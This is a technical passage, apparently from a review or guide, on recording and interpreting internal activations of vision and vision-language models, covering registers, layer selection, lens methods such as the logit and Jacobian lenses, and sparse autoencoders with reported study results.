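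Darcet and colleagues trained the model with a few extra input vectors, called registers, that belong to no part of the image, and the high-norm patches disappeared. On one benchmark, the score of a method that finds objects from the feature maps rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 but fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to avoid retraining a large model, which is expensive. They located the high-norm patches in many images and averaged each neuron's activation over those patches. In OpenCLIP, fewer than ten neurons in one layer were consistently very active there. They then added an empty extra position to the input. For each of these neurons, they copied the highest activation to the new position and set the activation at every other position to zero.

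The high norms moved out of the image and into the new position. On DINOv2, a probe on this position identified ImageNet classes with 84.5% accuracy, the same as on the original outliers, compared with 73.3% on a central patch. Zeroing the neurons without providing another position for the information reduced OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. The model depends on these vectors, so deleting them as noise would damage what the researcher is trying to study.

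Each model needs checking for such patches. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiments and confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2. But they also found high-norm patches in small models, including OpenCLIP-B, and a patch in DINOv2-L that attracted a lot of attention without having a high norm. In PVT, a transformer that shrinks its grid of patches from stage to stage, a probe recovered the position of high-norm patches perfectly, but these patches were worse than ordinary ones for classifying the image. A plot of norms alone therefore can't establish what high-norm patches contain.

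Registers also solve only part of the problem. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) compared each patch with the CLS token and checked whether the most similar patch lay inside the annotated box around the object. It did in 42.7% of images for a standard vision transformer and 41.5% after adding registers. For OpenCLIP, the share fell from 39.8% to 37.6% with registers, while a ResNet reached 68.4%.

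Shi and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring half of the patches from the input images, and accuracy hardly changed. The background pixels were therefore not needed, even though the vectors at those positions resembled the model's summary of the image. Shi and colleagues attribute this resemblance to training on whole-image labels with unrestricted attention, which lets information about the object spread into the background. Restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller model raised the share from 50.1% to 59.8% but lowered classification accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%.

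A recording should keep the registers, although they are commonly discarded after the last layer. When Drexlin and colleagues added DINOv2's four registers to the average patch vector, R² for mean colour rose from 0.735 to 0.820. They also trained a decoder to rebuild images from patches and registers. When they replaced only the registers with those from a recoloured copy of the image, the rebuilt colours shifted towards the copy's. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a model that reconstructs 3D scenes from several images. The model adds registers to every frame and uses them to exchange information between frames, so they hold information about the whole sequence.

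It is less clear how registers compare with the high-norm patches they replace. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on both in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*. Removing the five most active register features reduced the similarity between the model's original and altered patch representations by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for the high-norm patch features.

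This comparison is weak evidence that the two play different roles. Varma et al. labelled the longest 2.37% of DINOv2-small's patches as outliers, but Darcet et al. and Baxevanakis et al. both found no true outliers in that model. Removing the five least active register features also had almost the same effect (47.05%), so the size of the drop doesn't depend on what the features represent.

### Why the last layer is often a poor choice

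Many researchers record the last layer by default because it is the model's output, but training shapes that layer for one task. CLIP-style training, for instance, only requires a single vector that matches the right caption, so the last layers can drop details that the caption doesn't mention.

Bolya and colleagues tested this layer by layer. They froze three large encoders: their own, which matches images to captions; DINOv2, which learns from images alone; and AIMv2, which learns to write captions. They then trained small models on the activations of different layers and measured performance on tasks such as answering questions, detecting objects and estimating depth. On tasks far from an encoder's training, performance tended to peak well before the last layer and then decline. DINOv2, for example, was best at visual question answering in its middle layers.

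Their own encoder has 50 layers. The table shows its scores when they connected different layers to a language model and fine-tuned the encoder while keeping the language model fixed.

| Layer | Questions about text and charts | Captioning | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 65.5 | 112.8 | 76.9 |
| 47 | 65.9 | 115.7 | 78.1 |
| 50 (last) | 56.6 | 116.7 | 75.9 |

The last layer loses more than nine points on reading text and charts, but it is slightly better than any other layer at captioning, the task closest to how the encoder was trained. Bolya and colleagues suggest that the final layers, about six in a 24-layer model, work as a decoder that assembles the summary vector. The general information is still in the model, several layers before the output.

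Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. Improvements to the training recipe raised object detection from the best layer by almost 10 points, but most of them barely improved detection from the last layer. Someone who recorded only the last layer would have concluded that the changes had hardly improved the model's internal representation.

A reasonable approach is to record every fourth layer on a small dataset, find where the property of interest is easiest to read, and record the neighbouring layers in full. The final score should come from images not used to choose the layer, because the best of many layers can score well by chance.

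### Denoising steps

Recording a diffusion model's activations at every denoising step multiplies the storage by the number of steps. With 50 steps, an image model of the size used in the storage table produces about 1.4 GB per picture. In a standard diffusion model, only the partly denoised picture passes from one step to the next, and the network recomputes its activations at each step.

The input at a given step is a mixture of picture and noise. In one common form it is

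xₜ = t·x₀ + (1 − t)·ε

where x₀ is the clean picture, ε is random noise, and t rises from 0 to 1 during generation. Suppose one value of the picture is 2 and the noise there is −1. At t = 0.9 the network receives 1.7, which is close to the true value, while at t = 0.1 it receives −0.7. Early activations can therefore support only broad guesses about the picture. Early steps usually settle the layout and later ones add detail, so a recording from one late step shows the result of the layout decision but misses when the model made it. Averaging over steps hides the timing too.

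Researchers can record the network's internal states while it generates a picture, but they can't label the picture until it is finished. Alternatively, they can take a labelled photograph, add a known amount of noise and run the network on it once. This makes it easy to train a separate probe for each noise level.

High-norm positions also depend on the denoising step. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, found them mainly in the middle layers of a diffusion transformer. They were weaker at higher noise levels, so a researcher who checks only a noisy early step could miss them. Excluding these positions from the training loss made the generated images slightly worse. Adding registers to both the diffusion model and the image encoder that supplies its training targets improved a standard measure of image quality from 5.89 to 4.58 (lower is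 better).

### Software for recording

Recording software uses hooks, which are functions that run whenever the model reaches a named point, such as the output of layer 10. A hook can save or replace the activation there.

Prisma, Joseph and colleagues' toolkit for image and video transformers, provides hooks for more than 75 models, including versions of CLIP and DINO and the video encoders ViViT and V-JEPA. Its hook points have the same names as those in TransformerLens, a widely used toolkit for language models, so researchers can adapt existing code fairly easily. They can store activations on disk, which is faster for repeated use, or recompute them as needed, which saves memory. Prisma also includes tools for ablation and circuit analysis, small practice models of one to four layers, and over 80 trained SAEs. For CLIP, there are separate SAEs for the CLS token, the image patches, and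 all positions together.

Prisma has no place for actions or predicted futures. Challagundla and colleagues built WorldModelLens, released in June 2026, to supply these for world models. To connect a model, the researcher writes an adapter with four required methods:

- `encode` turns an observation and the previous state into a distribution over codes.
- `transition` computes the next state, with an action if the model uses one.
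- `initial_state` supplies the state before any observation.
- `sample_z` draws a code from the distribution.

Five optional heads decode a picture, predict reward, predict whether the episode continues, choose actions, and estimate future reward. The adapter lists which heads the model has, so an analysis can skip the missing ones. DreamerV3 has all five, PlaNet has a decoder and a reward head, and I-JEPA has none.

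The software stores each activation under a name and a time step, so a researcher can request the code z at step 5 or change it only between steps 10 and 20. For long recordings, it can move activations from the graphics card to main memory or disk and store them at half precision.

Challagundla and colleagues timed one step of I-JEPA at 202.5 milliseconds without the software and 227.4 with inactive hooks, an overhead of about 12%. Recording every activation took 1,360.4 milliseconds, 6.7 times as long as running without the software. Continuous monitoring would therefore have to record activations at only a few places. The timings are provisional because the hardware details and the number of runs are still missing.

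The developers have demonstrated the full set of analyses only on I-JEPA. They ranked patches by the attention they received and by their contribution to the prediction, estimating the contribution by gradually changing each patch from an average vector to its real one. In three of the four layers they tested, the two rankings showed no clear relationship. Keeping only the most-attended patches to save space would therefore discard many that matter to the prediction. *SinkPruner* (2026) reports a related problem in vision-language models, where attention in the image encoder peaks at high-norm patches in repetitive regions.

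I-JEPA predicts hidden parts of still images and takes no actions, so this demonstration provides little evidence about how well WorldModelLens handles long sequences. The software is at an early stage, and some adapters re-implement a model's design without loading its published weights. The documentation lists the adapters that load them, and anyone studying a particular trained model should check that list before recording.

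## Describing image states in words

A recorded visual token is a list of several thousand numbers that a person can't interpret without a description. Visual tokens are easier to describe in vision-language models than in other vision models because they pass through a language model that already has a vocabulary. A small network called the connector first converts each patch's vector into the language model's input format. A lens compares a visual token with vectors that stand for words and returns the closest matches.

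### One procedure, three lenses

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, point out that the older lenses share one procedure with their own. It needs a set of candidate descriptions, each with a reference vector rⱼ, and has three steps:

1. Score the activation h against every reference vector, sⱼ = f(h, rⱼ).
2. Keep the k highest scores, for example the top five.
3. Return the descriptions that belong to them.

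The lenses differ in their reference vectors and in the scoring function f.

| Lens | Reference vectors | Score | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | The vector that each vocabulary entry has at the model's input | Cosine | A word or part of a word |
| Logit lens | The columns of the unembedding matrix W_U | Inner product | A word or part of a word |
| LatentLens | Activations of words inside captions, from several layers | Cosine | A word together with its caption |

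The choice of score can change which reference vector ranks first. The inner product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, so a long reference vector can rank first just because of its length. The cosine divides this sum by the lengths of both vectors, so only their directions affect the score.

Suppose the activation is h = (2, 1), the vector for "cat" is (1, 0.5) and the vector for "the" is (3, −1). The inner product is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for "cat" and 6 − 1 = 5 for "the", so "the" ranks first. The cosine is 1 for "cat" and 0.71 for "the", so "cat" ranks first. The rankings differ because the activation points in the same direction as "cat", but the vector for "the" is almost three times as long as the one for "cat". A language model uses the inner product to choose its next word, so the inner product is appropriate for predicting output but less suitable for describing what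 a patch shows.

### The logit lens on LLaVA

A lens labels one position at a time, so it is useful only if the visual token for a patch holds information about that patch. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, tested this on LLaVA 1.5, an open model that passes 576 visual tokens from CLIP to a language model. The information could have been elsewhere, because high-norm background patches can hold a summary of the whole image.

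They collected 4,318 photographs in which the model named a small object correctly but failed to name it once it was covered with noise. This excluded objects that the model could guess from the rest of the scene. They then replaced selected visual tokens with an average visual token and counted how many correct answers became wrong.

| Visual tokens replaced | Average number | Describing the image | Yes/no question | Open question |
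|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's patches | 12.6 | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object's patches and their neighbours | 33.4 | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Patches ranked highest by a gradient method | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| High-norm (register) positions | 3.1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Random patches | 40 | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The information is mostly at the object's position and just around it. The comparison with register positions is uneven because it replaces only three tokens, but it shows that the model can usually name the object without those tokens. The figures for descriptions and yes/no questions are all whole multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, so they probably come from about 40 photographs. The same pattern was even stronger in LLaVA-Phi, a related model that was apparently tested on several hundred photographs, judging by the percentages. Replacing the object's patches and their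 neighbours made 83% to 96% of its correct answers wrong.

Neo and colleagues then applied the logit lens to 170 photographs with larger objects. At the best layer for each photograph (on average, about layer 26 of 33), the top word for 23.7% of the object's patches was the object's name. Choosing the best layer separately for each photograph inflates this figure, but counting only exact names lowers it, because the lens often returned something more specific. For a patterned sweater, for example, it returned "diam" (probably the start of "diamond") and "cross". In a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B, only 6.5% of the visual tokens matched.

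The method's success on visual tokens is surprising. The logit lens suits text because training pushes the vector at each position towards the next word, but a visual token has no next word to predict, and LLaVA's training scored only the text of its answers. Earlier work had also found that decoding the connector's output through the vocabulary gives meaningless results. Neo and colleagues suggest that the language model's layers add word-like information to whatever vectors they receive, as they learned to do with text.

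This could also put words where nothing in the image explains them. In a photograph of apples, some background patches produced numbers, perhaps a count of the apples. Replacing those visual tokens left the description unchanged, and the numbers still appeared in the lens, so they probably came from the language model itself.

### Comparing patches with words in context

Krojer and colleagues argue that the older lenses use the wrong reference vectors. An input embedding represents a word without its context. By the middle layers, the vector for "stories" in "a building with many stories" differs from the one in "a book of stories", and a patch showing a tall building should resemble only the first.

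LatentLens ran about three million short descriptions of parts of photographs through each language model and stored the vectors at eight layers, with up to 20 contexts for each vocabulary entry. A visual token from any layer can match a stored vector from any other. For a patch of a church tower, one close match was "clocks" in the phrase "large tower with clocks". The stored vectors take up about 26 GB for each language model, but a random 1% of them worked nearly as well.

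The team tested 15 VLMs. They built nine by connecting each of three language models to each of three image encoders and training only the connector. The other six were ready-made. For each sampled patch, the team gave GPT-5 the image with the region marked and the top five words from one lens. GPT-5 judged 68% of visual tokens interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens, averaged over models and layers.

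People checked 1,020 of these judgements, and their agreement with GPT-5 had a Cohen's kappa of 0.68. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If people and GPT-5 each accept half of all cases, a kappa of 0.68 means they agree on 84% of them, compared with 50% by chance.

The judge was reliable but lenient. It needed only one suitable word out of five, and that word could name a related idea or something elsewhere in the picture, so the 68% is not the share of patches that the lens names correctly. LatentLens also takes all its words from descriptions of photographs, so even a poor match is more likely to suit a photograph than a random vocabulary entry, which may be punctuation or a word fragment. This advantage may account for part of its lead.

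Results varied widely between the ready-made models. LatentLens reached 86% on Molmo-7B-D but only 33–35% on two larger models, LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The logit lens's results varied more with layer depth. In the nine purpose-built models, it stayed below 25% at early layers, but it reached 60–80% at late layers in those built on the language model OLMo. A tuned lens did not improve the results.

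Visual tokens from DINOv2 were about as interpretable as those from CLIP, although DINOv2 was trained without text. Replacing the connector with a single linear map also made little difference. DINOv2's states therefore seem to contain many of the categories that words name, in a form that such a map can translate. Despite their interpretable tokens, models using DINOv2 scored 4.4 out of 10 for captioning, compared with 6.8 for models using the other two encoders.

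Visual tokens at the language model's input resembled text representations from its middle layers more than those from its input. With OLMo and the image encoder SigLIP, most of the closest matches for a visual token at layer 0 came from layer 8. With Qwen2-7B and SigLIP, the closest matches for visual tokens at every layer came from layer 16. The connector seems to produce vectors that resemble words the model has already interpreted in context. This helps explain why comparing them with raw input embeddings often fails.

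The logit lens also measures something slightly different from LatentLens. On a patch containing printed text, LatentLens returned "couch" while the logit lens returned "potato", which is a plausible next word after "couch" but does not describe the patch.

### The Jacobian lens

LatentLens finds the words that an activation resembles, and Krojer and colleagues did not test whether those words affect the model's answers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define a lens by its effect on output instead. Their Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation would make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. It works in four steps:

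1. Run a prompt through the model and choose a layer l and a position t.
2. Calculate how much each coordinate of the final layer, at position t and at every later position t′, would change if each coordinate at layer l changed slightly. These rates of change form a matrix, the Jacobian.
3. Average the matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts to get a single matrix Jₗ for the layer.
4. Multiply an activation by Jₗ, then apply the model's usual final steps to score every word.

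In symbols:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t
logits = norm(Jₗhₗ) · W_U

In the earlier example, h = (2, 1). If the later layers swap the two coordinates on average, then Jₗh = (1, 2). Without normalisation, "cat" scores 1 + 1 = 2 and "the" scores 3 − 2 = 1, so the Jacobian lens ranks "cat" first. The logit lens ignores the later layers, treating Jₗ as the identity matrix, so it ranks "the" first.

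The Jacobian lens averages over many prompts to separate words that an activation generally makes available from words that it promotes only in a single context. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, and Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that it tends to show the final answer and miss unspoken intermediate steps. The plain logit lens showed much of what the Jacobian lens did, but less reliably in early layers.

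The main tests of the lens used Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model was asked to think of a sport, "Soccer" scored highly on the lens just before the answer. Swapping the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions in the activations made the model answer "Rugby". This effect is partly a result of the method, because the lens selects directions by their influence on output.

In another experiment, which provides stronger evidence, the researchers split the model's vector for a concept into a part made from 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They rescaled both parts to the same size and used each separately to replace one concept with another. The lens part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

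The paper calls the part of an activation that a few lens directions can express the J-space, and argues that it works like a global workspace. In neuroscience, global workspace theory proposes that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared store that many brain processes can use. With the J-space suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. The paper limits its claim to function, takes no position on whether the model has experiences, and notes that a transformer lacks several features of the brain's proposed workspace.

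The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations, so this lens can't describe most of the internal state. The basic version also covers only concepts that are a single vocabulary entry. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and in the last few layers it switches to predicting the next word.

### Absent objects in LLaVA

*Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, applied the Jacobian lens to hallucination, where a model describes things that are not in the picture. The author showed 39 photographs without a lamp to LLaVA 1.5 and asked whether each contained one. The model said yes every time, and it also said yes to all 39 questions about objects that were present.

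The author then ranked the object's name among the 32,000 words in the vocabulary at the image positions. The names of objects in the picture had a median rank of 16. The name of an absent object had a rank of 111 if the question mentioned it and 430 if it did not. Mentioning an object in the question therefore made its name easier to read from the image positions, but the name still ranked well below those of objects in the picture. When the question offered a choice, such as "a lamp or a dog", the model picked the right object 75 times out of 78.

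The internal state thus contained the information needed for a correct answer, but the model still answered yes in the yes/no format. LLaVA 1.5 doesn't always say yes, however. In Neo and colleagues' yes/no test, removing the object's patches and their neighbours changed about half of the answers to no, although those photographs were chosen partly because the model did not guess.

In another test, exchanging the "dog" and "cat" directions at the input positions changed a description of a Dalmatian on grass to a "cat with black and white spots standing on grass". The full change required about 1.25 to 1.5 times the strength of an exact exchange. Exchanging the directions for two unrelated words at the same strength had no effect. Replacing "car" with "plane" added a sky that was not in the photograph, so the direction for a word can also encode the object's usual surroundings.

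This is exploratory work on one model and 13 object categories, and the author produced the code and text with AI assistance. The author reports that a plain logit lens gave essentially the same readings as the Jacobian lens inside the language model. The Jacobian lens made a difference only in CLIP's own layers, which have no vocabulary. There it could identify the right word among 45 candidates after the author averaged the patches and corrected for words that score highly on every image.

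### Whether the words come from the image

A lens always returns the best matches, however poor, so a patch with no recognisable content still gets five words. A property with no word in the model's vocabulary never appears. Even common objects can be missing, since only 56 of the 80 object categories in COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, are single entries in Qwen3-VL's vocabulary.

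The more serious objection is that the words may reflect language habits that the model has attached to the image. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Language Overwrites Vision* that training pushes visual tokens too far towards text. They collected the vectors of words in captions and found the few directions along which these vectors vary most. The leading directions were nearly the same across collections of captions, so they probably reflect general properties of language. Visual tokens also had large components along them.

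The researchers removed these components with the formula

v′ = v − Σᵢ((v − m)·kᵢ)kᵢ

where v is the visual token, m is the average text vector and each kᵢ is one of the leading directions, with length 1. For example, if v = (5, 1), m = (1, 0) and the only direction removed is (1, 0), the result is (1, 1). The first coordinate returns to its average for text, and the second stays the same.

For several patches, the logit lens returned "a", "in" or punctuation before the removal and "bench", "deck" or "refrigerator" afterwards. The examples are 11 patches from four images, presumably chosen to illustrate the effect, so they do not show how often it happens. Probes for the 80 COCO categories give broader support, since they scored higher at every layer after the removal. Removing directions can't add information, so the object names were already there but harder to extract.

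The removal also reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object, from 35.2% to 29.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 52.8% to 45.6% for LLaVA 1.5, though LLaVA 1.5 also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were present. Saini and colleagues attribute the improvement to the loss of text bias, but there is a simpler possible explanation. If all visual tokens share a large component, removing it makes the differences between them easier for any method to read, whether or not that component came from text.

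A researcher can correct for a shared component without changing the model, by subtracting each word's average score over many images. Suppose the average visual token is (2, 0). With the earlier word vectors, it scores 2 for "cat" and 6 for "the", while the activation (2, 1) scores 2.5 and 5. Subtracting the averages leaves 0.5 for "cat" and −1 for "the", so "cat" now scores higher under the inner product as well. The forum post used this correction in CLIP.

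Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, retrain the model instead. They report that logit lens maps often fail on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL, and they attribute this to attention moving information out of the visual tokens. Their extra training objective raises the probability of "cat" on patches inside a box drawn around a cat and lowers it on patches outside, which produces much sharper maps. However, these maps describe the retrained model, so they are weaker evidence of how a model without this training represents an image.

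### A lens made from the model's reading heads

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, found that the visual tokens still contain much of the information in a form that the plain logit lens misses. They started with optical character recognition (OCR), the task of reading printed words in a picture. This task has an unambiguous answer, because a picture of the letters b-i-r-d corresponds to one word, whereas a picture of a bird could also suggest "animal" or "feathers".

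Researchers placed random English words on photographs and looked for attention heads whose output promoted the printed word. Replacing the output of the top 10% of heads with an average left all four tested models unable to read the words. When they forced these heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing, the model produced "feathers", so the heads translate more than printed text into words.

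Each head multiplies the vector it attends to by two matrices, W_V and then W_O. Adding these products over the selected heads gives one matrix:

L = Σ W_O W_V

The verbalization lens multiplies an activation by L and then applies the logit lens. It returned meaningful words from layer 0, before the language model had processed the image. On the same GPT-5 test, it was about as good as LatentLens on three of the four models. On the fourth, LLaVA-NeXT-34B, where LatentLens had done poorly, it scored 40.5 points higher.

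The lens also gave much higher probabilities to an object's name in photographs that contained the object than in random photographs without it, so its output depends on the picture and not only on habits of language. But random photographs are an easy comparison, because an object's usual surroundings may be enough to suggest its name. Saini and colleagues used a harder case, photographs of dining tables without the cups, bottles or people that often accompany them, and found that the unmodified model frequently described these missing things. Testing the verbalization lens on such photographs would show whether it responds to the object or to its surroundings.

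It was less successful at locating objects. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the overlap between its maps and the true outlines averaged 0.190 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.161 for the logit lens. Feucht and colleagues suggest this may be partly because general information about the image is stored at arbitrary positions.

To test whether the model uses what the lens reads, the researchers used an approximate inverse of L to turn the output vector for a word into a direction in the visual tokens. They removed the direction for one object, added the direction for another, and asked the model for a description. When they replaced "ant" with "iPod" in Qwen3-VL-2B, the model described an iPod resting on a green plant stem. The edits worked best when they added the new object at several times the strength of the old one. They tested the edits only on Qwen3-VL models.

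These edits are good evidence that the words correspond to something the model uses when it describes a picture, but they also show that the words leave out a lot. The iPod had the ant's glossy, reddish-brown finish, and the cat in the forum post kept the Dalmatian's spots. In both cases the model stored the original animal's colour or markings at least partly outside the direction for its name.

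## Splitting image and video states into features

A description in words leaves out part of what a visual token contains, such as the ant's colouring that ended up on the iPod. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from the activations alone, so it can find textures and shapes that have no common name.

### Training an SAE on image patches

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the procedure on a small scale to ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier that Sharma had fine-tuned to recognise 70 families of aircraft. The model's last stage divides a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid and computes a vector of 768 numbers for each square, so about 8,000 training photographs give 392,000 vectors. Sharma subtracted the average vector, which carries no information about individual squares, and trained an SAE with 8,192 features to rebuild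 the rest. On new photographs, the rebuilt vectors accounted for 99.8% of the variance.

Larger studies train on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and use bigger dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) used 24,576 features for CLIP, 32 times the width of its activations. Joseph and colleagues used 49,152.

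Sharma's SAE penalises the total strength of its features. Many newer SAEs instead use a TopK rule, which keeps the k strongest features and sets the others to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active features directly. Suppose an activation is x = (4, 3, 1), the dictionary has four directions, and the strength of each feature is the inner product of x with its direction. A real SAE learns separate weights to compute these strengths.

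| Feature | Direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | (1, 0, 0) | 4 |
| Feathers | (0, 1, 0) | 3 |
| Sand | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Wheel | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.6 |

With k = 2, the SAE keeps "blue" and "feathers" and rebuilds the activation as 4 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 1, 0) = (4, 3, 0). The error, (0, 0, 1), has a squared length of 1, compared with 26 for x, so the copy captures 1 − 1/26, or 96%, if the average activation is zero. With k = 1, the copy is (4, 0, 0) and captures 62%.

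Real activations need many more features. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on CLIP's summary vectors and found an R² of 31.3% with one active feature, 66.8% with 20 and 74.9% with 50. The sparser SAEs had more interpretable features, so the researchers settled on 20 active features. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, say the best level of sparsity is still hard to identify in practice.

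Some features never become active on any input. These dead features waste part of the dictionary, and training can't easily revive them because an inactive feature has no effect on the error. Joseph and colleagues added a loss term to reduce the number of dead features, but many remained in some layers. In their SAEs for CLIP's CLS token with k = 64, only about 5% of features were alive at layers 1 to 3, compared with more than 93% from layer 8 onwards. The CLS token starts out identical for every image and accumulates information through the layers, so the early layers contain little for the features to describe.

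A high R² doesn't guarantee that the copy keeps what the model needs, since a small part of the variance may decide the answer. Researchers therefore also insert the rebuilt activation into the model and measure its loss, which is lower when the model predicts better:

recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with copy) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

"Loss with zeros" is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. A perfect copy scores 100%.

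### Denser features than in text

Joseph and colleagues found more than 500 active features per patch in CLIP, compared with 12 to 74 per token in GPT-2 Small. They suggest that an image patch may contain more information than a text token. GPT-2 can also take in about twenty times as many tokens as CLIP has patches. If one image holds about as much information as a full GPT-2 input, dividing 500 by 20 adjusts for this difference and gives 25, which is within the range for text. Another possible reason is that the training methods were developed for language.

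The number of active features also depends on how accurately the SAE has to reconstruct its input. Most of the SAEs for CLIP's patches explained 98% or 99% of the variance. At layer 10, a much stronger sparsity penalty reduced the average to 89 active features, but explained variance fell to 72%. Even with the number limited to k = 64 or k = 128, Joseph and colleagues still found features that responded to several unrelated things.

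In some layers, the model did slightly better with the SAE's copy of an activation than with the activation itself. For the last layer of CLIP, the loss fell from 6.7622 to 6.7578, so the copy "recovered" 103%. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE removes noise, but they haven't established the mechanism.

The CLIP result is hard to judge because the intact model's loss is barely below 6.908, the loss from guessing evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This is probably because the calculation left out the factor by which CLIP normally scales its scores. The evidence from DINO is somewhat better. The intact model's loss was 1.885, compared with about 7.2 with zeros. Using the copy at layer 7 lowered the intact model's loss by less than 1%, to 1.869.

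### Measuring whether a feature has one meaning

A feature is monosemantic if it responds to only one kind of thing. Pach and colleagues developed a score for how monosemantic a feature is. They use a separate image encoder, DINOv2, to measure the similarity of every pair of images in a large set. A feature's score is the average of these similarities, with each pair weighted by the product of the feature's strengths on the two images. If a feature has strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0 on three images, only the pair formed by the first two has any weight, so the score is that pair's similarity.

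They tested the score against human judgement with 1,000 questions, each answered by three people. Each question showed the top images for two features and asked which set was more focused on one thing. The majority answer matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement rose from 56% for pairs of features with nearly equal scores to 94% for pairs with very different scores.

The best single neuron in CLIP scored 0.01, while the best SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the SAE. In an SAE no wider than the layer it was trained on, about 90% of features also beat the original neurons, so sparsity helps even without a larger dictionary. As SAEs grew beyond four times the layer's width, the average quality of their features fell, but the number of good features kept rising.

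The score depends on which encoder is used to measure similarity. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) scored the features of two models, using each model to measure similarity for its own features. VideoMAE, a video encoder, scored about 0.97, and DINOv2 scored 0.32 to 0.37. When CLIP was used for both, each scored 0.67 to 0.68. VideoMAE probably places all clips close together, so the original gap is weak evidence about its features.

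### Testing features by changing them

When the images that most activate a feature are similar, they show what the feature responds to, but the model may not use that feature. To test whether it does, Stevens and colleagues compute the SAE's reconstruction of an activation and save the difference between the two. They then change one feature, rebuild the activation, add the saved difference back and run the rest of the model.

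In the earlier example, setting "blue" to 0 changes the copy from (4, 3, 0) to (0, 3, 0), and adding the error gives (0, 3, 1). Only the blue part of the activation has changed. If the researcher didn't add the error, the "sand" part would also disappear, and they couldn't tell which change affected the output.

Stevens and colleagues selected the wing of a blue jay in a photograph and found a feature that responded to blue feathers. Suppressing it changed the classification to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In another test, they suppressed a "sand" feature in DINOv2 at every patch of a beach scene. A probe that labels each patch then relabeled the sand as "earth, ground" and "water", while its labels for the other patches hardly changed. The examples are convincing, but Stevens and colleagues give few numbers, so it is unclear how often such edits work.

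Pach and colleagues measured the effect on LLaVA's answers more systematically. They set one feature in LLaVA's CLIP encoder to a high value at every image patch and asked the model to describe the image in one word. They used CLIP to score the similarity between that word and the 16 images that activated the feature most strongly. With a plain white image as input, steering raised the average score over 1,000 features from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, photographs scored 0.283 with their correct class names and 0.185 with random ones. Steering closed about two thirds of the gap between the score for the original answers and the score for correct class names.

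Giving a feature a negative value can suppress its concept. As Pach and colleagues lowered a "knife" feature, LLaVA first described the knives on a chopping board as wooden utensils and then left them out, but it still mentioned the strawberries. They suggest that suppressing features could filter out harmful content before it reaches the language model.

SAEs can also help compare models. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the paving of Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 feature responded most strongly to lamps. Another CLIP feature responded to crashes in both photographs and cartoons. The researchers conclude that training on captions teaches CLIP more abstract concepts.

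This is plausible, but failing to find a feature in one SAE is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) found apparent features for depth and perspective in SigLIP, an encoder trained on captions. Earlier work had reported these as unique to DINOv2.

### Unstable dictionaries

Training an SAE twice can produce two different dictionaries. Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, propose a remedy for large vision models. An ordinary SAE can place its directions anywhere, as long as they rebuild the activations well. An archetypal SAE has to build each direction as a weighted average of real activations:

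d = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where the weights w are at least zero and add up to 1. This ties the dictionary to the data and leaves less room for two runs to differ. A relaxed version allows small departures from the averages to improve reconstruction. On DINOv2, it found separate features for a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws, and these were more distinct than the features of an unconstrained SAE.

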